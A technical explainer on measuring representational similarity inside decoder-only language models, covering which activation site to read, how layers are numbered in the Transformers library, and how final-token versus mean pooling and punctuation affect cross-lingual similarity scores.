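# Measuring how similar a language model's internal representations are: where to read, which token, and how input formatting misleads

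## Activations, layers and what it means for two of them to be similar

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and revises them through a stack of layers before predicting the next word. To measure representational similarity, a researcher gives a model two texts, records the vectors it computes for each, and calculates how alike they are. Researchers use this method to test whether a model represents a sentence and its translation in a common form, at what depth the representations of two languages become more or less alike, or whether two separately trained models have a similar internal organisation. The scores take little compute, but they are easy to misread because they depend on where in the network the vectors come from, which word's vector stands for the whole text, and which punctuation mark ends the text.

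### One sentence through the network

The English sentence "The river froze in January." and its French translation, "La rivière a gelé en janvier", are *parallel sentences*, meaning that they translate one another. Only the English one ends in a full stop. Small mismatches like this arise when the two halves of a dataset come from different sources.

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into *tokens* (words, word fragments and punctuation marks), which are the model's input. The English sentence might become six tokens (The, river, froze, in, January and the full stop) and the French one nine (La, riv, ière, a, gel, é, en, jan, vier), though the cuts vary by tokeniser. Translations of the same sentence often differ in token count. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) cites 2023 work by Petrov and colleagues in which the same sentence took 1.5 to 5 times as many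 tokens in some languages as in English.

This report covers decoder-only transformers, the GPT-like design that produces text from left to right. Such a model looks up each token's *embedding*, a vector of *d* numbers, in a table. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists a width *d* of 1,024 for Qwen-0.5B and 3,072 for Gemma-7B. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Gemma-2B has 18 layers and Qwen-7B has 32. An *activation* is the vector a model computes for one token at one point in the network.

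Each block updates every token's vector twice, once through attention and once through a feed-forward network, the *MLP*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write both updates as additions. With the normalised inputs that *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) spells out, they are

$$u_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x_1^{\ell-1}),\dots,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

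$$x_i^{\ell} = u_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{norm}(u_i^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $i$ is the token's position in the text and $\ell$ is the block number. The vector $x_i^{\ell-1}$ enters the block, $u_i^{\ell}$ is the same vector after the attention update, and $x_i^{\ell}$ leaves the block. The embedding is $x_i^0$. $\mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}$ are functions with weights learned in training. The operation norm rescales a vector to a standard size before either function acts on it, while the copy outside the brackets keeps its original size.

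Attention is the only part of the block that carries information from one position to another. It consists of several heads, and the output at position $i$ is the sum over all of them:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^{\ell,h}\;\mathrm{norm}(x_j^{\ell-1})\,W_V^{\ell,h}W_O^{\ell,h}$$

For each head $h$, the weights $a_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ add up to 1 and set how much position $j$ contributes. The matrix $W_V^{\ell,h}$ maps the vector down to the head's smaller width, and $W_O^{\ell,h}$ maps it back to width $d$. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention *causal*, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. At "January", the sum therefore includes five tokens and excludes the full stop that follows. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers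 (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width $d$.

Deleting the English full stop therefore leaves the activations of the other five tokens unchanged in every layer, provided the tokeniser still splits the rest of the sentence the same way. But it changes which token comes last. The *final token* of the English text is the full stop, and the final token of the French text is the fragment "vier". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gives the usual reason for reading a text at its final token, which is that causal attention lets that token draw on every earlier one. This is true of both final tokens, but the vector of a punctuation mark is still a different kind of thing from the vector of the end of a month's name.

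Because both updates are additions, the vector that leaves block $\ell$ is the embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added at that position so far:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_i^{k} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{k}\Big)$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*, a view of the transformer that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A researcher can record the stream itself after a block, or only what the attention or the MLP has just added to it. "Layer 12" alone therefore doesn't specify the *activation site*, the exact point where the reading is taken. Published formulas can also be wrong about how the stream is computed. Li and colleagues give one in which the attention output feeds the MLP but is never added to the stream, although they correctly write in the text that attention adds its output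 to the stream.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that most current models use the block described above, with attention first and the MLP second. In PaLM, an older Google model, the two run in parallel, so the MLP works on the vector that entered the block. Some recent models don't use a plain sum. DeepSeek (2026) replaced the single stream in its V4 models with several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix at every layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) analyzes models of this type with tools that researchers can adapt to several streams. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot built its Kimi K3 on "Attention Residuals" (Kimi, 2026), in which the input to each attention or MLP step is a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). Anyone who reports a similarity "in the residual stream" of such a model has to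 specify which vector they mean.

### Three comparisons, and which of them share coordinates

Papers on representational similarity use much the same vocabulary for three different comparisons. A researcher may compare two inputs in one model, such as the river sentence and its French version, or a statement about a city from one dataset and a hotel review from another. A researcher may also compare two layers of one model, or two models, usually on the same inputs. These comparisons differ in whether the two vectors use the same axes.

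When one model processes an English input and a French input, the same weights produce both vectors. At a given site in a given layer, the 17th number of the English vector therefore lies along the same axis as the 17th number of the French vector. These shared axes make it meaningful to compare the vectors by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

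Activations from two different models can't be meaningfully compared by taking their cosine directly. If the models' widths differ, the cosine is undefined, and even if the widths match, the coordinates need not correspond. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024), a paper on shrinking models, proves this using an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or reflection and so preserves lengths and angles. If we multiply the embedding table by $Q$, change each block's input matrices to undo the rotation and its output matrices to restore it, and change the model's last matrix to undo it once more, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original on every input. Yet every vector $x$ in its residual stream has become $xQ$. Normalisation doesn't interfere, because it only rescales a vector by its length, which $Q$ preserves. (The proof is for the common RMSNorm;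 models with the older LayerNorm must first be converted, which also leaves their output unchanged.)

The simplest case is $Q = -I$, which flips the sign of every number in the activation. The two models compute the same function, but the cosine between their activations for the river sentence is −1. The cosine between the activations for the English and French sentences is the same in both models.

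In theory, then, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, but some stand out in trained models. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, a training algorithm that normalises each dimension separately. There is no reason to expect the same axes to stand out in two models trained independently, so they are little help in matching one model's dimensions to the other's. A model and its fine-tuned version are more likely to be an exception, since fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. Otherwise, models have to be compared through the relations between representations within each one. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) computes a table of cosine similarities between the words of a shared vocabulary for each model, then compares the tables.

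For two layers of one model, the *SliceGPT* argument gives the opposite answer, that a cosine between the residual stream at layer 10 and at layer 20 is at least well defined. The rotation works only if a single $Q$ applies from the embedding through all the layers to the output matrix, as *ARO* (2026) states explicitly. If only one block's output is rotated, it no longer matches the vector it is added to. The residual stream therefore has one coordinate system throughout the model. The neurons inside the MLPs do not share axes across blocks in this way. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, ties the vector to its own axes. Each block has its own set of axes, so neuron 40 of one block has no particular relation to neuron 40 of the next.

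The cosine between two layers can be uninformative even though they share a coordinate system. The vector after block 11 is the vector after block 10 plus block 11's output, so the two tend to point the same way whatever the text. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that neighbouring layers in the Llama and Qwen models it tested all had very high cosine similarity, often close to 1. It attributed this to *anisotropy*, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions regardless of input.

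Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, removed much of that common direction and still found adjacent layers similar. He averaged the final-token activations over texts about one mathematical concept, such as groups or metric spaces, and subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 with the same concept's vector at the next layer, and the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. But vectors he built from 90 randomly drawn texts gave the same figures, so a cosine of 0.9 between adjacent layers is not evidence that the model has preserved a concept.

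### One pair or a whole set

Similarity can be measured between two vectors, for example to check whether a sentence is near its translation. It can also be measured between two whole sets of vectors, to check whether the French sentences are arranged relative to one another as the English ones are. The results can differ completely.

Suppose a researcher has $N$ English sentences and their French translations, and reduces each sentence to one vector. The English vectors become the rows of an $N \times d$ matrix $A$, and the French vectors become the rows of a matrix $B$, in the same order. A pairwise score compares each row of $A$ with the corresponding row of $B$ and averages the results. A set score such as *CKA* (centred kernel alignment) measures how the rows of $A$ relate to one another, does the same for $B$, and compares the two patterns. A *nearest-neighbour score* checks whether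 sentences that are close together in $A$ are also close together in $B$.

Pairwise scores and set scores can differ widely, even for vectors with only two numbers each. Suppose the English vectors for two sentences are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the French vectors for the same sentences are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each sentence's English vector is perpendicular to its French one, so the average pairwise cosine is 0. But the French set is the English set rotated by 90 degrees, so the cosine between the two vectors within each language is the same, 0.6. A set score that ignores rotation would therefore show an exact match between the languages.

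Something like this happens in real models. In Gangloff's experiment, each concept's vector changed from layer to layer, but the similarities between concepts barely changed, with an agreement of 0.98 to 0.99 between two layers. Much of the change in the vectors was one transformation that the concepts shared. A linear map fitted on three quarters of the concepts predicted the remaining concepts' vectors four layers later with a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when assuming the vectors had not changed. Gangloff points out that the agreement between layers may be somewhat too high, because the experiment used the same texts at every layer and their sampling noise carried over.

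The opposite failure is also possible. In a strongly anisotropic model, every English sentence has a high cosine similarity with every French sentence, so the average over translation pairs is high even if translations are no more similar than unrelated sentences.

Set scores are also the ones that work across models, because $A$ and $B$ need not have the same number of columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines representational similarity for two models or two layers given identical inputs. A study of translations departs from this definition, because row $i$ of the two matrices comes from different texts that correspond only in meaning. Any other difference between the texts, such as a missing full stop, also affects the score.

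### The measurement as a chain of choices

A similarity figure depends on several choices. The researcher first chooses the inputs, then the activation site, then which token's vector represents the text, or how to average over several tokens' vectors (*pooling*). How each text ends also matters, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The researcher then chooses a similarity score and a baseline, which is the value to expect from texts that do not correspond.

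*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) takes 2,000 translated news sentences as inputs and reads the residual stream after each layer. It represents each sentence by the average over all its tokens and compares sentences using cosine similarity. For the baseline, it compares each Finnish sentence with 50 randomly drawn English ones and averages the cosines. *LinguaMap* (2026) also averages over tokens and takes cosines between matched prompts in English and another language, starting from the embedding layer.

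Li and colleagues also read the residual stream at the end of each layer, but they represent each text by its final token alone. They used Google Translate to translate both the statements and the instruction that precedes them, so that the wording of the prompt would not differ between the 16 languages they studied. Because the statement comes last in the prompt, the vector representing the whole text is that of whatever token ends the translated statement, which could be a full stop, another script's sentence mark or a piece of a word.

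## Choosing which part of a layer to read

A transformer block has at least five places where representations can be read, and the model has one more before the first block and another after the last. The table lists them in the order the model computes them, using the symbols from the equations above ($L$ is the number of blocks).

| Activation site | Symbol | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
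| Embedding output | $x_i^{0}$ | How alike are the texts before any context comes in? |
| Attention output | $\mathrm{Attn}_i^{\ell}$ | What does this block bring in from other tokens? |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | $u_i^{\ell}$ | What does the MLP have to work with? |
| MLP hidden units | (inside the MLP) | Which neurons respond to the text? |
| MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}_i^{\ell}$ | What does the MLP add at this position? |
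| Residual stream after the block | $x_i^{\ell}$ | What information do later layers receive? |
| Output of the final normalisation | $\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{L})$ | What does the model predict the next token from? |

### From the embedding to the final normalisation

Some comparisons of languages, such as the one in *LinguaMap*, start at the embedding. This reading is most useful as a control, because any similarity there comes from the tokens themselves and not from the model's layers. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied how models represent whether a statement is true, and ended every statement with a full stop so that true and false statements would have identical final-token embeddings.

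*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from corrupted inputs, records the attention output separately from the residual stream. It calls the attention output "layer-only activations", which readers could easily mistake for the output of the whole block. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which looks for word identity and inflection in models' activations, mainly reads the residual stream but also tries the outputs of the attention heads.

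The state between attention and the MLP, $u_i^{\ell}$, matters when the question is about the MLP itself. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that move a sentence's representation from a region specific to its language towards a region that languages share. For each neuron, they added its contribution alone to $u_i^{\ell}$ and checked whether the sum lay closer to the centre of the shared region. They could not have started from the stream after the block, because it already contains the contribution of every neuron in the block. They also compared translations at the stream after the block and at the neurons.

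In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) used neuron activations throughout. They ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through the model BLOOM, averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a verse, joined the averages from all layers into one vector per verse, and computed cosines between these vectors. Some neurons are active whatever the text, which raises every cosine. The paper's alignment score removes most of this effect by taking the average cosine between translations and subtracting the average between unrelated verses.

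In Llama-type models, the MLP computes two sets of hidden values and multiplies them together, so "the neurons" could mean either set or the product. Zeng and colleagues read the product when they repeated the experiment on LLaMA-2. When Vicidomini held one of the two sets constant to see what it contributed, the sign of the result depended on whether the intervention came before or after the non-linear function.

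Mixture-of-experts models replace a block's MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, each with its own hidden units. A router picks a few experts for each token, so two sentences that differ by a single word may go through different experts. The hidden units of different experts correspond no better than those of different blocks. The experts' outputs still add up to one vector that goes into the residual stream, so the other sites in the table remain usable.

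In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can also read the routing weights. Each token has one weight per expert. The weights add up to 1, and experts the router did not select get zero. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models Using MoE Routers*, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026) average these weights over all the tokens of a text to get its overall use of each expert, then measure how far the distributions for two languages diverge. They argue that routing weights are better suited to averaging than hidden states, in which features that point in different directions can weaken or cancel one another.

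Bandarkar and colleagues tested this directly by using the two kinds of average as training targets. A small model scored 37.4 on Hungarian benchmarks after ordinary training on translated texts. It scored 38.1 when training also pulled its routing weights for Hungarian towards those for English, and 36.9 when training did this with hidden states instead. For Sinhala, the corresponding scores were 26.1, 26.8 and 26.3. The test covered only one model and two languages, and what works well as a training target may not work well for measuring similarity. They also note that similar routing does not by itself imply similar hidden states.

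The residual stream after the block is a common choice for comparing languages. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to compare English phrases with their translations into nine languages in Gemma-2-2B. DeepSeek's V4 models have parallel residual streams, so this site is no longer a single vector. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash start out identical but soon diverge, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.40 between them in the rest of the model.

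Following only one of those streams through the model would be misleading, because the earlier and later layers rely mainly on different streams. In the first 22 layers, 32 of the 44 attention and MLP modules take their input mainly from stream 0 or stream 1. In the remaining 21 layers, 36 of the 42 modules take it mainly from stream 2 or stream 3. One alternative is to read each module's input, which is a single vector the model forms as a weighted mixture of the streams. Averaging the streams because they look alike is riskier, since *Ablate and Rescue* found that streams with a high CKA score can still contribute unequally to the model's output.

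Researchers can divide a block more finely than the table does. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, sampled 11 sites in every layer. Six are in the attention module: its normalised input, the query, key and value vectors, the joined output of the heads, and the final attention output. The other five are the MLP's normalised input, its two sets of hidden values, their product, and the MLP output. Because these vectors differ in width, the researchers compared every pair of sites with linear CKA, using the same tokens as rows throughout. A 32-layer model has 352 sites and 61,776 pairs. They sampled the residual stream only in normalised form, as the input to a module.

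### What has accumulated and what a module adds

The main decision is between the residual stream, which holds everything written so far, and the output of one module, which holds only what that module adds. Suppose a token's residual vector $r$ has length 10, and a block adds an update $\delta$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to it. The cosine between the vector before the block and the vector after it is

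$$\frac{r\cdot(r+\delta)}{\|r\|\,\|r+\delta\|}=\frac{100}{10\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.995$$

The update is perpendicular to the original vector, yet the two readings are almost the same. After ten such updates, all perpendicular to one another, the cosine with the original vector is still 0.95. We should therefore expect high similarity between neighbouring layers of the residual stream.

The same thing can happen when we compare two texts at one layer. Suppose an English sentence and its French translation enter a block with the same vector of length 10, and the block adds an update of length 1 to each. The updates are perpendicular to each other and to the original vector. The cosine between the residual vectors afterwards is 100/101, or 0.99, while the cosine between the updates is 0. Now suppose the two sentences enter with perpendicular vectors of length 10, and the block adds the same update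 of length 1, perpendicular to both. The updates have a cosine of 1, and the residual vectors have a cosine of 0.01. The residual cosine measures whether the two languages are in a similar state at this depth, while the update cosine measures whether this block changes them in the same way.

The size of the updates depends on depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured them in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The residual vector grew rapidly in length from layer to layer, and the module outputs grew more slowly. The size of the updates relative to the stream was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The paper attributes the general decline to normalisation and training. Each module receives an input of standard size, so its output can grow as fast as the stream only if its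 weights grow, and most training runs penalise large weights. A flat stretch in the second half of a residual-stream profile may therefore mean only that the updates there are too small to change the vector's direction much.

Reading module outputs also has drawbacks. A module's output doesn't show whether something an earlier layer wrote is still in the stream. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a module that adds almost nothing gets the same weight in a profile as one that changes the stream substantially. It helps to plot each output's length, relative to the stream's, next to its similarity score.

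### Where the site changes the result

Neighbouring layers can look alike in the residual stream even when the vectors they add to it point in partly opposite directions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between different layers' total contributions (attention plus MLP), averaged over about 100,000 tokens. For adjacent layers the average was about −0.2, and it went as low as −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families they studied, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

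If two updates have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first, so on average most of what a layer writes survives the next layer. But Patrawala and colleagues found that this removal is selective. They analysed how a block responds to small changes in its input, and found that it cancelled some of the strongest directions in the previous block's update almost completely and reinforced others by about half. When they doubled one block's contribution, the next block opposed it more strongly, which is evidence that it responds directly to what the previous block wrote. The effect was absent from a checkpoint of OLMo 7B taken 5% of the way through training, so it isn't built into the architecture. A reading of the stream after any one block can therefore include material that the next block will remove.

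Attention outputs tended to align with the attention outputs of other layers, while MLP outputs tended to oppose both the previous MLP's output and the attention output just before them. Some kinds of token also produce more reversals than others. Patrawala and colleagues counted a reversal whenever two adjacent blocks had a cosine below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an average of 12.4 reversals for a newline and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Punctuation and numbers were among the tokens with the most reversals, so the module outputs of two texts may differ just because the texts end in different kinds of token.

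Vicidomini's study, from July 2026, compares the sites on a different question, which is how well each one separates true statements from false ones. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as a correct and an incorrect statement of what kind of object the Sun is. For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted the final-token vector of the false sentence from that of the true one, and then found the single direction that best captured these differences. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along this direction than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Vicidomini fitted a separate direction for the stream, the attention output and the MLP output in 14 models. These are the results for four of them, at the block where the stream separates the statements best:

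| Model | Residual stream after the block | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.821 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.859 |

Attention scored higher than the MLP in all 14 models, though in four of them the lead was below 0.03, the smallest difference Vicidomini treats as real. The attention output also scored higher than the residual stream in all 14, even though the choice of block favoured the stream. A likely reason is that the stream carries a lot of information besides whether the statement is true.

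Vicidomini then kept the direction fitted to the stream after the best block and tested whether the MLP's output moved true statements towards the true side of that direction. It did so at that block in 13 of the 14 models, but one block later it moved them the other way in all 14. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the average gap between true and false statements went from +0.575 to −0.926. The MLPs appeared to push against the truth direction immediately after the block where it was clearest.

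A control experiment showed that the turn's timing was an artifact of the measurement. When Vicidomini fitted the direction at other blocks, the turn moved too. In the dense models (those without experts), it came one block after the fit wherever there was a clear direction. The stream after a block contains that block's MLP output, so a direction fitted there partly reflects that output. When the direction was instead fitted to the stream just before the MLP, the MLP usually opposed it even at the same block. Attention supported it, but the stream before the MLP already contains the block's attention output, so this result has the same flaw.

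The cleanest comparison uses a direction fitted at an earlier block, before the attention and MLP outputs being compared are added to the stream. With this direction, the MLPs of the dense models still opposed it nearly everywhere and attention still supported it, but the MLPs of the two mixture-of-experts models did not follow the pattern consistently. The opposition is real but weak, since removing the part of the MLP output along the direction raised the AUC by only 0.014 on average. When measuring similarity, it is better to compare a module's output with the stream from before that module wrote to it, because otherwise the output is partly being compared with itself.

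### Layer numbers and the last entry

Many researchers get the residual stream from Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face, which can return a list called `hidden_states`. According to the *Transformers documentation*, this list has one entry for the embeddings plus one for the output of each layer, so a model with 32 blocks gives 33 entries, numbered 0 to 32. Entry 12 is the stream after the twelfth block, which a researcher who counts blocks from 0 would call layer 11. Two papers that report a peak "at layer 12" may therefore be referring to adjacent blocks.

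That description doesn't mention normalisation. Tsatsos (2026) checked the library's code for Llama and Qwen2 models in version 5.19.0 in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which tests whether classifiers trained on one model's activations still work on its successors. Entries 1 to $L-1$ are the raw residual stream, but entry $L$ is the stream after the final normalisation, so the list doesn't include the raw output of the last block.

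This means the last point of a layer profile can't be compared directly with the others. The normalisation in these models divides the vector by its size, which leaves cosines unchanged, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, which can change them. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the learned weights are 0.1 and 1, the vectors become proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Real residual streams have a few very large coordinates. Tsatsos found that these dominate raw cosines and therefore declined to interpret raw cosines. If the final normalisation shrinks or enlarges one of these coordinates, the similarity score can jump at the last layer even when the last block does nothing unusual.

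*LinguaMap*'s profile runs from the embedding to the last layer, and any such profile taken straight from this list ends on a normalised point. The code in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space* (2026), which turns patients' records into vectors, takes the last entry and labels it "final-layer activations". This can be a sensible choice for a single summary vector, because the model makes its prediction from the normalised state, but readers can't tell from the label whether the vector has been normalised.

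The simplest remedy for a layer profile is to leave out the last entry. To keep the last block, a researcher can read its raw output with a *hook*, a function that copies a module's output while the model runs. Hooks are also necessary when the standard list leaves out intermediate states. Huginn-3.5B, for example, passes its vectors through the same group of blocks many times, and the list doesn't include the state after each pass. *The Ignition Index* (2026) places a hook on the last block of the group and collects up to 32 activations per input.

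### Checking and reporting the site

A hook in the wrong place is easy to miss, because it still returns vectors of the right width. Gemma-2 applies an extra normalisation to the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding them to the residual stream, so a hook on the MLP captures its output before that normalisation. Vicidomini caught this by checking whether the attention output plus the MLP output equalled the change in the stream across the block. In Gemma-2, the typical error was 94% with hooks on the modules and less than one part in ten million with hooks after the extra normalisation.

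A module's name does not reliably show what it computes. In Gemma-2, `post_attention_layernorm` is the extra normalisation of the attention output, whereas in Llama and Qwen it is the normalisation before the MLP. Vicidomini ran the check in 32-bit precision because subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors at lower precision can leave mostly rounding error.

A layer number should be reported with the model's total number of layers and whether counting starts at 0 or 1. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) plots depth on a scale from 0 to 1 so that models with 28 to 36 layers can share an axis, and it lists each model's layer count, which lets readers convert back to layer numbers. A complete description of a reading might be "residual stream after block 12 of 32, counting from 1, before any normalisation; `hidden_states` entry 12, Transformers 5.19.0". The description should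 also state whether a module's output was read before or after any extra normalisation and, for a model with several streams, which stream or mixture the vector comes from.

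## Choosing between the final token and an average over tokens

At each site, the river sentence has six vectors and its French translation has nine, but a similarity score needs one vector per text. Researchers usually take the final token's vector or average the vectors of all the tokens, and these methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### The case for the final token

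Under causal attention, only the final token can draw on the whole input. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text, infers from this that the final token can be interpreted as containing a summary of the sequence.

The model also predicts the next word from the final token's position. After the last block, it normalises that token's vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier positions can affect this prediction only through attention, so anything in the input that changes the next word must reach the final token's vector at some layer.

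The final token can attend to the whole text, but its vector may not store the text's meaning. Models are trained to predict the next token, and after a full stop this may require little more than the topic, the style and the fact that a new sentence is beginning. Everything else doesn't have to be copied into one vector, because later tokens can still attend to the earlier positions. In the middle layers, where many studies look for meaning shared between languages, the final token's vector may also not yet contain the information eventually used for the prediction.

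### Many tokens predict a translation better than one

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared these options using translated sentences in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The sentences came from novels and were 40 to 80 tokens long, with 1,000 to 3,000 pairs for each of six languages matched with English. For English and Italian, they represented each sentence by its last token, by the average of its last several tokens, or by those tokens' vectors joined end to end. They scored each option with Information Imbalance, which measures how close a sentence's nearest neighbour in one language is to it in the other.

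Representations built from many tokens predicted the translation better than a single token did. All three methods scored best in the central layers but differed elsewhere. In the early layers, averaging over more tokens helped and joining them did not. In the deep layers, averaging kept improving with more tokens and gave the best score of the three. This is probably because joining keeps the vectors in order, so it compares the tenth token from the end in English with the tenth from the end in Italian, even though translation moves words around. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the pairs, the score fell to chance at every layer, so averaging alone doesn't produce the effect.

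The "last token" in this experiment is usually a word or part of one, because the researchers first removed the last two tokens of every sentence. Those tokens were consistently punctuation, such as a full stop and a closing quotation mark, and made the sentences look alike for trivial reasons. The experiment therefore shows that an average holds more information about the translation than a token near the end of the sentence. It doesn't test whether the model stores a summary at the full stop, where the sentence is complete.

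### What a full stop stores

The best evidence that the final token's vector can hold a whole sentence comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026). McCoy, Soulos and colleagues took the full stop's vector from seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and trained a separate six-layer transformer to write out the preceding text from this vector alone. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched word for word. For simple sentences such as "The captain helped the baker", the transformer was right every time, at every language-model layer they tested. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for sentences with more varied syntax. The transformer had to recover who helped whom, so the vector contains word order as well as the words.

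These texts are much simpler than 40 to 80 tokens of a novel, and a purpose-built decoder can extract information that barely affects a vector's direction. McCoy and colleagues also rescaled every coordinate first so that a few extreme ones would not dominate, which a cosine between raw vectors doesn't do. The decoder recovered English words in their English order, and a French translation shares neither the words nor the order. The vector at a full stop could therefore encode a whole sentence and still be no closer to the vector at the full stop of its translation than to the one at any other full stop. This would reconcile the result with that of Acevedo and colleagues.

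A decoder's success also doesn't show that the language model itself uses the information stored at the full stop. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 and on a DeepSeek and a Gemma model. They fine-tuned all three to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then they replaced some of the vectors with zeros, one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the full stops and question mark, and as sufficient if accuracy held up when they zeroed everything else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's.

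In GPT-2, the question mark accounts for most of this. On its own, it kept accuracy high in the last five layers, as expected, since it ends the question and the model answers from the end of its input. In the first five layers, the full stops were necessary but not sufficient.

Another of their experiments isolates the full stop better. They replaced the vector of the first full stop in a prompt, for example the one after "Dave is nice", with the vector of the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another prompt, then asked whether Ben was purple. The DeepSeek model gave the answer that fitted "Ben is purple" a little over 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, and Gemma hardly responded. In some models, then, the full stop carries usable content mainly at certain depths. A layer profile read at the full stop may partly reflect when information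 passes through that token, and the depth at which this happens differs between models.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that articles and punctuation also carry a surprising amount of context. Deleting stopwords, articles and commas from the input lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and on BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. Deletion also makes a text ungrammatical, so the lower scores are weaker evidence that these tokens store context than the experiments on vectors are. Still, the results are a reason not to exclude all punctuation and function words from an average on the assumption that they carry no information.

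### Information that appears before the end

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to final-token readings for a different reason. Many studies train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the last token's activations to separate true statements from false ones. For "Boston is in the US.", this assumes that the full stop carries the whole signal. But the statement becomes true or false at "US", and the model may not carry that information to the full stop.

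Their own probe uses every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. Across 16 models and three datasets, it outperformed true/false probes trained on the last token and transferred better to new subjects. But a three-way classifier trained on the last token alone did about as well on the kind of statement it was trained on. The last token did contain the signal, and much of the improvement on those statements seems to come from adding the third category. The last-token classifier transferred less well to other subjects.

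The objection also applies to averages. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the first six words can't show whether the statement is true, but a plain average gives them most of the weight. In any text, the vectors of the early tokens reflect only a small part of what the text says.

### Formulas for pooling

Let a text have $T$ tokens, with vectors $x_1^{\ell}$ to $x_T^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. Final-token reading takes $x_T^{\ell}$. *Mean pooling* gives every token the same weight:

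$$\bar{x}^{\ell}_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}x_i^{\ell}$$

*Position-weighted pooling* gives later tokens more weight, since they have seen more of the text:

$$\bar{x}^{\ell}_{\text{pos}}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i\,x_i^{\ell},\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+T}=\frac{2i}{T(T+1)}$$

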